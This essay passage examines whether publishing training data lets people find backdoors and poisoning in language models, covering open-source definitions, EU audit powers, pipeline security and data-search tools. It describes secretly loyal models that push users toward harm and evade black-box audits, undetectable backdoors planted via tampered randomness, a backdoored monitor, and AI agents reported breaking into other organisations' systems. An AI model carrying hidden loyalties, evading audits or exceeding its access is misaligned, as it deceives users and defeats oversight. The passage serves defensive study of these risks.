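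Retraining from scratch is not always necessary, either. Hirundo closed the gap in Qwen3-Coder's code security by training the finished model further, although Alibaba had not published the original data. But the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* could survive further training. How often developers can repair a model without its data is therefore also an empirical question.

### Turning the argument into a rule

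Whether or not models contain backdoors, the Free Software Foundation wants their training data made public as part of its campaign for people's freedom to run, study, change and share the software they use. Self (2025) states the principle in *Your digital life isn't yours*, an article for the Foundation: "Unless you control the software, the software will control you."

In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation published a preliminary view that an AI application is free only if its software is free and both its training data and the scripts that process them respect the same freedoms. It made a limited allowance for data such as personal medical records. FOSS Force reports that the Foundation would call a model trained on secret medical data nonfree, but might consider it "ethically excusable" to use the model for a vital job such as diagnosis. Kooyman and Siewicz added in 2025 that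 users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. They described the criteria as a work in progress and had not decided whether it could ever be justifiable to use a model whose training data are unavailable.

The Foundation's demands in 2026 were more specific. In March, after learning that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book to which the Foundation holds the copyright, it urged the company to give every user the "complete training inputs", the model, the training settings and the source code. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the statement. In April, it said users need the same items to control their computing, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Releasing all of these items would be close to full openness. No experiment could refute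 the Foundation's position, because even a perfect backdoor detector would not give users the freedom to study and rebuild a model.

Schneier also accepted that developers of medical AI often can't share patients' records, and suggested calling models trained on private data "open weights" instead of open source. His objection was partly about the label, and a person could agree with it without believing that every model needs public data to be safe.

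Debian's guidelines determine which software may enter "main", the core of its archive. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), Zhou tried to bar from main any model released without its original training data or training program, even if it had a free licence. Eight other developers seconded the proposal. It did not specify whether such models could go into a separate section for nonfree software, and it called their release "a generous act". Debian's *Appendix C.1 -- Related Efforts for Reference* notes that some of these models might satisfy the Open Source AI Definition but not Zhou's rule.

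Debian never voted on the proposal. Discussion opened on 21 April 2025. On 5 May, according to a reply on Debian's mailing list, Zhou still called the proposal "mature" but did not want to rush people who were drafting alternatives. Zhou withdrew it three days later, explaining that the community was "underprepared to vote on this" (quoted in Kurt, *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025). Hartman withdrew a rival text the same day, partly to prevent an accidental vote (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025). Debian did vote on AI in August 2026, but that vote was about whether contributors could use language models in their work (*General Resolution*, 2026). They can, if they take responsibility for the results, according to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*.

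## The case that public data are neither required nor enough

People who doubt the need for a rule like Zhou's draw on two independent arguments that are easy to confuse. The Open Source Initiative argues that people can modify a model without its training data, so a definition of open source need not require that data. Zingg and colleagues argue that even if a developer published everything, users would still have to trust the developer.

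### Modifying a model without its data

The usual definition of open-source software requires developers to share source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program. The Open Source Initiative set out to find the equivalent for AI. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Volunteers who analysed existing systems rated the code for training and data processing as more important than the data for modifying a system.

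Most people change models without using the original training data. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to know about its products fine-tunes the finished weights and never touches the trillions of tokens they were trained on. The Open Source Initiative called training data "a benefit, not a requirement" in its August 2024 announcement, *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition*, on the grounds that the model has already learned what was in them. It also said that training data are not source code. People wrote the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, line by line, and others can reliably rebuild it. A language model, by contrast, learns behaviour that its developers often can't predict or explain, through a training process that they struggle to repeat.

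In reply to the announcement, one critic said that fine-tuning is like adding a separate package to a program, not like changing the program itself. This is partly right, because someone who wants the model as it would have been without a particular document has to retrain it, which requires the rest of the data. But few people who modify models want this.

The Initiative's other reasons are legal. Patients may let a hospital train a model on their records but not publish them. Communities protect much Indigenous knowledge in ways that don't fit open licences. EU copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not pass copies on. The Initiative noted in 2024 that the Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, appeared to be legal to share in Japan while its legality was before the American courts. It asked whether a model trained on such data would be open source only in Japan.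 There may also be no dataset to publish, as when several hospitals use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their records.

A strict rule would also penalise developers for being open about their data. The Initiative suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on much the same questionable material as that in the Pile, but this is harder to prove when a company keeps its data private. It concluded that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

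That prediction now looks too pessimistic. Several groups train fully open models, and the Initiative itself reported in 2025 that more open datasets were becoming available. Some medical models can be fully open too. Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) describes Meditron FO, a framework from the Swiss university EPFL for building fully open medical models on top of Apertus and other models. Requiring public training data would still exclude models trained on a hospital's private records, which may be the most useful records for training.

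### The security question this leaves open

The Initiative's main argument is about whether people can change a model, while Johnston complained in *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* that they can't find out what is wrong with it. If a model has learned what its data contained, it has also learned any backdoor in them. A company could fine-tune such a model for years without noticing the backdoor.

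The Open Source Initiative has given different accounts of whether its Definition is meant to help with this. In its FAQ, the Initiative says the Definition does not guide or enforce trustworthy development, which it calls a separate conversation. But its 2025 report lists "security validation against data poisoning attacks" among the checks the Definition makes possible for people who build on open models. In the Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James writes that nobody can fully inspect a model, or verify that its output is trustworthy, without the code and "the training data or information".

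The last two words of that phrase are the problem, because nobody can search a description for poisoned documents. In Steen-James's own example, by contrast, researchers had the full dataset and the checkpoints for Ai2's OLMo, which let them add new facts to the training data and watch the model memorise and forget them.

The legal reasons show that requiring data would have drawbacks, but not that users can do without the data. A hospital may be entitled to keep its records private and still call its model open source, but that doesn't help outsiders check the model for a backdoor. The Open Source Initiative may yet revise its position, since by November 2026 it had begun a series of meetings on the Definition's future, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

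One commenter on the 2024 draft wanted developers to release all the data and every random number used in training, so that anyone could make an exact copy of the model. Another asked whether an exact copy was possible.

### Four differences between software and language models

Zingg and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that openness protects the users of software better than the users of language models. The first is that there is no practical way yet to confirm that one of today's largest models was made from its published data and code. Unlike people who compile the same source code, two people who train a model on the same data with the same code will almost certainly get different results, because small variations in the computation add up. A reviewer who retrained a model and got different weights couldn't easily tell whether chance or a secret change to the data was responsible,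 and few organisations could afford to try. Researchers have proposed other ways to prove how a developer made its weights, but Zingg and colleagues consider none of them practical yet for frontier models.

Even if somebody solved that problem and proved that the published data produced the weights, language models would still be hard to interpret. The data are too vast for people or current tools to examine in enough depth, and nobody can reliably predict from the data or the weights what a model will do. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which the text an attacker wanted the model to learn never appeared word for word in the training data. They add that low interpretability may hamper attackers too, because an attacker can't be sure what effect the poisoned data will have.

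People on both sides cite a 2022 proof by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, which covers a much simpler kind of model than a language model. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in such a model while using clean data and the normal training procedure, by tampering only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to the data and the weights. The commenter who wanted exact copies saw this result as a reason to publish everything, while Zingg and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt that publication helps much.

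The proof supports the doubters more, because the altered numbers also look random. Publishing them would not expose the trainer, and anyone who repeated the training with them would reproduce the backdoor. A better remedy is to take the random numbers from a public source that the developer can't influence. Zingg and colleagues suggest a similar method for choosing training data, in which a developer publishes a hash of its whole dataset and a public source of randomness then determines which documents the model sees and in what order. A dishonest developer might have to plant more poisoned documents to be confident that the model saw enough of them, which could make them easier to find.

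Even after somebody finds a flaw in a language model, it can be hard to fix. Programmers can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines and sending out an automatic update. With a language model, further training may fail to remove the flaw or may make it harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues say that only retraining from scratch can guarantee its removal. Even then, there is no established way to send the new weights to everyone who downloaded the old ones, and some of those people will have modified their copies. Finding a backdoor is still valuable even if nobody can remove it, because users who learn of it can stop using the model.

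The remaining difference between software and AI models is harm to third parties. A software flaw mostly endangers the people who run the software and their customers, which gives them a reason to install the fix. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack on strangers has no reason to install a fix, and the developer can't recall weights it has published. This is a serious argument about misuse, but it has little bearing on backdoors, because a company that runs a backdoored model is usually a victim itself, or serves the victims, and wants the repair as much as any software user does.

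### Who takes the blame for poison

Publication also does less to identify a culprit for training data than for software. Investigators could trace the xz backdoor to the account that had submitted it, though not to the person behind it. If reviewers found 250 poisoned web pages in a published dataset, the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had collected them in good faith. The dataset would contain the same pages whether a stranger or the developer had written them.

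The excuse works less well for other data. If the poison were in fine-tuning examples that the developer said its own staff had written, suspicion would fall on the developer or one of its employees. A user deciding whether to install the model doesn't need to know who was responsible. That matters more to a court, or to anyone who hopes the prospect of exposure will keep developers honest.

### Insufficient does not mean useless

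Zingg and colleagues make a good case that publication isn't sufficient at present. To rule out a planted backdoor by examining the data, a user would need to know what the data were, that they contained no poison, and that the weights came from them and nothing else. Publication supplies only the first, but a user would still need publication even if someone solved the other two problems. A proof that the weights came from a dataset with a certain hash would do little to reassure a user if nobody trustworthy had seen the dataset. Zingg and colleagues also say that attested training, in which protected hardware signs a record of the data and code used, can give the public a full guarantee only if the data, code and weights are open.

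Showing that publishing the data is unnecessary would take different evidence, such as a reliable way to find backdoors from the weights alone, or someone users trust to inspect the data for them.

Publishing training data still has some use. Zingg and colleagues list the checks available to users of closed and fully open models. The table below adds open-weight models because users who wonder whether public data matter are often choosing between an open-weight model and a fully open one.

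| Check | Closed model | Weights only | Full openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try prompts and rerun benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Know which model is running | Only by comparing its behaviour | Yes, if the user runs it | Yes, if the user runs it |
| Examine the weights and internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review the pipeline code | No | No | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | No | Yes |
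| Repeat part of the training as a rough check | No | No | Yes |

Zingg and colleagues concede that a developer can't secretly substitute another model when users run the published weights on their own computers. A company that sells access to a closed model could test well with one model and serve customers a worse one. This benefit of openness comes from publishing the weights alone, so it is not an argument for publishing data.

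Their other main concession does favour publishing more than the weights. The pipeline is mostly ordinary code, so many people can review it, although they can't be certain the developer used that code.

At one point Zingg and colleagues go further, concluding that open data and weights do "not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". Their evidence here is weaker. They cite attacks designed to escape detection, which show what a skilled adversary can do. Many adversaries are less skilled, and a search that misses the best-hidden poison may still catch cruder attempts. Experiments can measure how often it does.

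### Deterrence and false security

Defenders of publication can reply that it doesn't have to catch every backdoor, because even a modest chance of exposure might deter a developer. A developer that weighs only money should not plant a backdoor if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose, exceeds what it hopes to gain. For example, a company might stand to lose $10 billion in business if caught, with a 10% chance that someone finds its backdoor and a 10% chance that the evidence then points to the company. Its overall chance of being caught is 1%, so its expected loss is $100 million. That would deter many companies, but perhaps not one under orders from its government.

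Zingg and colleagues answer that nobody knows how much openness deters developers when detection is weak. A software company has good reason not to distribute a program that differs from its public code, because anyone can rebuild the program from that code and compare the two. Without that check, they write, the company would have less reason to be honest, and perhaps none. With the numbers above, a developer that thought reviewers would find only one backdoor in a thousand would face an expected loss of $1 million. It could reduce that loss further by leaving the poisoned files out of the release.

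But leaving files out also carries risks. The developer would have to keep a second version of its dataset secret, and any employee who knew about it could reveal it. Reviewers may also later examine the published data with better detectors that don't exist yet. These risks probably have some deterrent effect, though nobody has measured it.

Zingg and colleagues also worry that openness can create a false sense of security. The website for Apertus, a model their own university helped to develop, shows how this might happen. On it, the Swiss AI Initiative describes the model's data, code and weights as "all documented and reproducible" and likens the model to open source. "Reproducible" may mean only that other people can follow the same steps, but a reader familiar with reproducible builds could take it to mean that they would get the same weights. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*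 (2026), a paper on image labels, gives a related warning that it is a mistake to call data clean because an audit has a high detection score.

Misplaced confidence in open models could lead people to check them less. Zingg and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for models under open-source licences, which may reduce scrutiny of them. That risk is a reason to be careful about what publication proves, and regulators could respond by keeping the duties in place. It would be a reason not to publish only if the scrutiny lost were worth more than the new checks that publication allows, and Zingg and colleagues do not measure this.

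In practice, they think no level of openness suits everyone. An open-weight release may be best for people who want to run and customise a model themselves, they think, because access to the data and pipeline currently does little to help them verify that the model is safe. For people with little technical skill, they think a closed model may be better, mainly because attackers can use published weights to improve their attacks. That reason doesn't apply to backdoors planted by the developer, which users have the fewest ways to check for in a closed model. They expect open data to become much more valuable if someone invents a good way to scan training text for backdoors, or if attested training becomes practical for frontier models.

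## The case for confidential audits and secured training

Some people think AI developers should be audited the way banks are. Outside accountants examine a bank's books, but the bank doesn't publish its customers' accounts. Similarly, they argue, users don't need to be able to download everything themselves if someone competent and independent inspects the training data and nobody can secretly alter the training pipeline.

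In a confidential audit, approved outsiders inspect data or code that the public does not see. This would avoid many of the legal problems with publication, because an auditor could read a hospital's records under a confidentiality agreement without anyone else receiving a copy. An audit could also reveal more than publication, since people who download a dataset see only the copy the developer chose to release, while an auditor inside the company could look at the storage that the training run read from, compare the logs with the code, and question the staff who collected the data.

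### What auditors would receive

To search for a backdoor as thoroughly as a reviewer of a fully open model could, an auditor would need everything that full openness would release. Audit proposals often include less than this, even when they use the phrase "full access".

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute names "full-access audits" as one of the two most important techniques for managing these risks. Auditors with full access to the model would retrain it as a criminal might, measure the worst harm it could then do, and help the developer decide whether to publish the weights. This is a sensible test for misuse, but an auditor could complete it without seeing any of the training data.

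The Institute also favours filtering dangerous knowledge, such as material on biological threats, out of the training data. It notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into this, but that the public doesn't know the details of their methods or how well they work. An auditor with the data and the filtering code could find out both.

### Regulators' powers in the EU

The EU's AI Act already gives officials some access. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, plus any other information it needs to check that they are obeying the law. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the documentation to explain where the training data came from, how the provider selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources. This is more than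 the public summary contains, but it is only a description. The Act also exempts many open-weight models with free licences from the documentation duty, unless they are capable enough to pose what it calls "systemic risk".

If the documents aren't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office, which enforces these rules, evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what evaluators may ask for, including the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. The regulation took effect on 10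 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Training data are not on the list, but it is open-ended. Some employees can presumably read the data, so the Commission could argue that it may ask for the data too. A provider could reply that the law grants access to the model, not to everything used to make it, and the regulation's wording doesn't settle the matter.

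The Act does name training data elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and policing. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it and can learn nothing more from the data and documents.

This power will be of little use for some time. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Even then, a company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model may be able to hand over only its own fine-tuning data, because it never had the text that someone else used to pretrain the model.

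The Commission, rather than the AI provider, chooses the outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models. It can pick them through an open call, from a standing list, or from the scientific panel that advises it. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or money with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous twelve months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they see confidential. The provider can object that an expert lacks independence or expertise.

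Providers that refuse to cooperate could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers can also be liable for giving incomplete or misleading information.

### Inspections that have taken place

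The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, says those requests followed incidents in which the two companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The copyright questions may touch on what developers trained on, but none of these reports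 mentions a search for poisoned data.

Courts have gone further and let outsiders search the data. In 2024 lawyers for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, used computers supplied by OpenAI to search its training data for the newspaper's articles. The lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some of their work, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper had requested. In a separate case brought by authors, a judge found in 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

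These cases show that outsiders can inspect a private collection without its becoming public, but also how much an auditor may depend on the company's machines and on its honesty about which files it has loaded. The lawyers also had an easier job than an auditor looking for a backdoor, because they could search for the text of articles they already had. The auditor usually doesn't know what the poisoned data looks like.

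### Guarding the pipeline

An audit covers the data as they were when the auditor saw them. A clean report gives little assurance if an employee can later change the data or replace the finished weights. The proposal therefore also includes security inside the developer, for which Banerjee and Aarne give a detailed list of measures.

They want developers to limit who can edit a dataset, keep it on storage that nobody can overwrite, and require more than one person to approve any change. Developers would regularly rehash the stored files to check that they haven't changed. They would also log every filter they applied, record the address and date of each web page, and note which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. Data from outside contractors would get extra scrutiny, ideally with records of everyone who had handled it.

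The filters need protection too, because an insider who weakened one could let an outsider's poisoned data through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters with samples already known to be malicious. They also suggest keeping the filters secret and dividing the work among teams so that few employees understand the whole system, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write text that passes it. A fully open developer would have to publish its filtering code, so it couldn't keep the filters secret. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing the work would reduce productivity and concentrate power in the few people who know the whole pipeline.

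Model signing is the main protection for finished weights. The developer computes a hash of the model's files and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed those files and that nobody has changed them since. This is safer than posting a hash on a website, because an attacker who takes over the website could replace the hash but couldn't forge the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025.

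A signature lets users detect a redistributor's alterations, but it doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. Developers can also sign checkpoints, so that an insider can't swap in a poisoned model between training stages. Protecting the weights within a stage is harder, because every training step changes them, leaving no fixed file to compare against. A developer could in principle save the weights at every step, along with the data used. But one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100,000 copies would take up about 14 million gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major bottleneck and call for research into cheaper methods.

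The proposed safeguards would require several people to approve a model before it goes into use, and someone independent to confirm that it matches the approved checkpoint. A log would record who approved the model, how they tested it and how it should behave.

These measures don't remove poison that was already on a web page when the developer collected it. Secure storage would preserve the poisoned page, so somebody still has to find it, and Banerjee and Aarne say that data auditing "remains significantly underdeveloped". They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker would need to submit about 250,000 for that many to get through, and those 250,000 would still be only 0.00029% of the text.

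The filter in this example helps, since planting 250,000 documents is much harder than planting 250. But the calculation assumes that the filter never removes harmless text. If it removed even 0.1% of the clean data, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also describes data filtering and model auditing as "fundamentally difficult problems", and expects awareness and implementation to be the main bottleneck for countermeasures overall. Protecting data from tampering therefore seems closer to practical use than finding poison in it.

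### When the developer is the threat

Internal security works only if the people in charge want it to, and they might be the ones who want the model to misbehave.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has deliberately made to advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The hidden party, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive of the developer. Some secret loyalties would resemble ordinary backdoors, with one trigger and one fixed action. A more capable model might look for opportunities in every conversation and decide how to help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for this more capable kind.

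A case from July 2025 shows what such behaviour might look like. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 in three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with certain extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger the behavior, but almost never when the user lacked those views or a different politician would benefit.

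The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models, using five techniques with 30 responses each. They found nothing when their questions didn't name the politician, even if the questions drew on knowledge of what triggered the behaviour. When the questions did name the politician, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of responses. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name.

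Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, Claude gave seven conversations the top score, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave three the top score, and one of them was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example would be enough to start an investigation.

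These samples are tiny, and 3% is a high proportion of poisoned data. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, only about one training token in 600,000 was poisoned. If the poisoned documents were of ordinary length, a random sample of 100 documents would have had roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of including any of them, so an auditor would have to scan the whole dataset. However, this loyalty took tens of thousands of training conversations to instil, while a simple backdoor in the same model took fewer than a thousand. If complicated loyalties generally need more data, an auditor would also have more poisoned data to find.

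The experiment supports giving someone access to the data, but the developer can't fill that role if it planted the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, invent a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. These executives might also have more to gain than an ordinary employee. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which secretly loyal models automate AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty.

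*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that nobody, including executives, should have unchecked access to the training pipeline. An outside auditor could help enforce this. If the developer had to send the auditor hashes of its data and logs during training, any records an executive later rewrote would not match the hashes. An executive who wanted to change the records before they were hashed would probably need help from employees, any of whom could report it. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler.

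A determined developer could still show the auditor one dataset and train on another. Attested training might prevent this, though Zingg and colleagues note that users would then have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware. The auditor's tools are another weak point if they come from the company being audited. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that screens other models' conversations, and recommends getting evaluation tools from an independent source.

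### Whether users can trust the auditors

Auditors may have reasons to please the company they inspect. Banerjee and Aarne mention Enron, among other corporate scandals, as a warning. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The EU's rules address this by having the Commission appoint the experts and consider their recent contracts, though such contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might leave few qualified people, since many experts on large models have worked for the companies that make them.

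Money and staff are a more immediate problem. The EU unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities, which hold the explicit power to see training data, are also behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission whom to contact about AI oversight, but only eight had done so by March 2026, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Governments could hire more people or charge developers for audits. But no staff could read trillions of tokens, so computing power and better search tools may matter more than extra staff.

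The public also can't check a confidential audit. If the auditors miss something, no outsider can find it in the data, even when better methods appear. Appointing several auditors and keeping the data for later inspection would reduce this problem. Auditors could also show their skill on a test. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-backed exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted attacks, the public would learn something about their ability without seeing the data, although the result might not hold for other kinds of attack.

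Governments can also be behind a backdoor, so an official audit may reassure only people who trust the government that conducts it. American officials worried about DeepSeek would be very unlikely to accept a clean report from a Chinese regulator, and a Chinese company might be just as wary of a report from an American regulator. People in countries with no such regulator would have to choose whose report to believe.

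To address foreign models, the EU also applies its rules to companies based elsewhere that supply the European market. The AI Office can fine those companies and, according to 高, order them to withdraw a model. This gives it some influence over a company that wants European customers, but much less over a developer that posts free weights online and earns nothing in Europe.

Requiring publication wouldn't solve this either, because a developer that can ignore a European auditor can also ignore a European order to publish its data. When a developer is willing to cooperate, a confidential audit helps the people who trust the auditor, while anyone can search a published dataset. For example, an American agency that doubted the Swiss model Apertus could examine its training data without asking Switzerland for permission.

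## What searching published training data can find

Anyone may search Apertus's training data, but searching it isn't easy. OLMo-2-32B, one of Ai2's fully open models, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues report in *OLMoTrace* (2025). At one document a minute, without stopping, a person would need about 6,000 years to read them all. Reviewers therefore rely on software to pick out the documents worth reading, and how well this works depends mostly on whether they know what they are looking for.

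### Searching for exact words

The simplest search is for a phrase. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search engines build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index based on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows each position. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The text and index together take seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo-2-32B's 4.6 trillion tokens.

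In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text that is less than half the size of the text itself. Building it took the equivalent of 50 days on one large computer, and they could then count the occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 computer-days. A university group could afford this, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to exact search.

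Ai2's tool OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a user's phrase. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, including the fine-tuning data, and keeps the most unusual ones. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by how many query words they contain, giving rare words more weight. This takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of the model's calculation in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

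Exact search can miss a source when the wording has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a standard measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each renamed variable had broken the match into short pieces that many other files also contained.

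*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine for trillion-token collections that can find a phrase even when a word has been added, dropped or replaced with one of similar meaning. This helps when an attacker has varied the wording of planted documents, but the searcher still needs a phrase to start from.

### Filters, classifiers and AI judges

Filters can search training data without a phrase from a particular attack. A keyword filter flags every document that contains a word on a list. It catches crude material with little computation, but it misses anything that avoids the listed words and flags harmless pages that use them, such as a news report about a crime. A pattern filter looks for a format, such as the fixed prefix and length of many passwords that programs use to log in to online services.

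An anomaly filter flags statistically unusual text, such as text with high perplexity or an odd phrase that recurs on unrelated websites. It would probably flag the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, but also many harmless documents, such as lists of product codes and badly scanned books. It might miss a well-written false article.

A classifier is usually a small model trained on labelled examples to score documents. It takes little enough computation to run on a whole dataset, but it tends to detect only the kinds of material in its examples. A language model used as a judge takes more computation per document but is more flexible, because a reviewer can describe in words what to look for.

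Judges can be fairly reliable on easy questions. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how relevant documents were to a model's answers, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with a human expert's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But deciding whether a document is on topic is much easier than deciding whether somebody wrote it to corrupt a model.

### Tracing a behaviour to its causes

Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a particular example had not been in its training data. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare, but that would take one training run per document. Influence functions estimate the change from the finished model.

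The calculation uses gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the model's error on that text changes as the weight changes. If training on a document pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the behaviour under investigation more likely, the document gets a high score. In symbols:

influence of document *d* on behaviour *b* = *g*(*b*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

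Here *g*(*b*) and *g*(*d*) are the two gradients, and *H* is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the error for each weight changes as any other weight changes. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* corrects for the model's error being far more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient, containing billions of numbers, for every document they want to score. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), but they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

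Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a whole dataset of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. They compressed each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but for 365 million documents that still comes to about 48 terabytes at two bytes per number. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the dataset, so the same search for OLMo-2-32B would take about 115 times as much.

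More recent work has not removed this problem. *STRIDE* (2026) presents a faster method and compares it with older ones on a model with 1.38 billion parameters. Two of the older methods were too slow to finish, so their running times are estimates based on partial runs. Another, TracIn, finished, but its predictions of how the model would change if trained on different parts of the data had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the actual changes.

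Even a method that is practical to run is useful only if it finds the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions do this. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, they knew the removed sentences were responsible, and they checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences.

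Influence functions found relevant training examples much more often for some patterns than for others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples had the right construction. The figure was 30% for reflexives, such as "the boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. When the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, the top examples were more likely to mention only one of the two places than both. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead people to blame the wrong data. Their models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the method may work differently on large ones.

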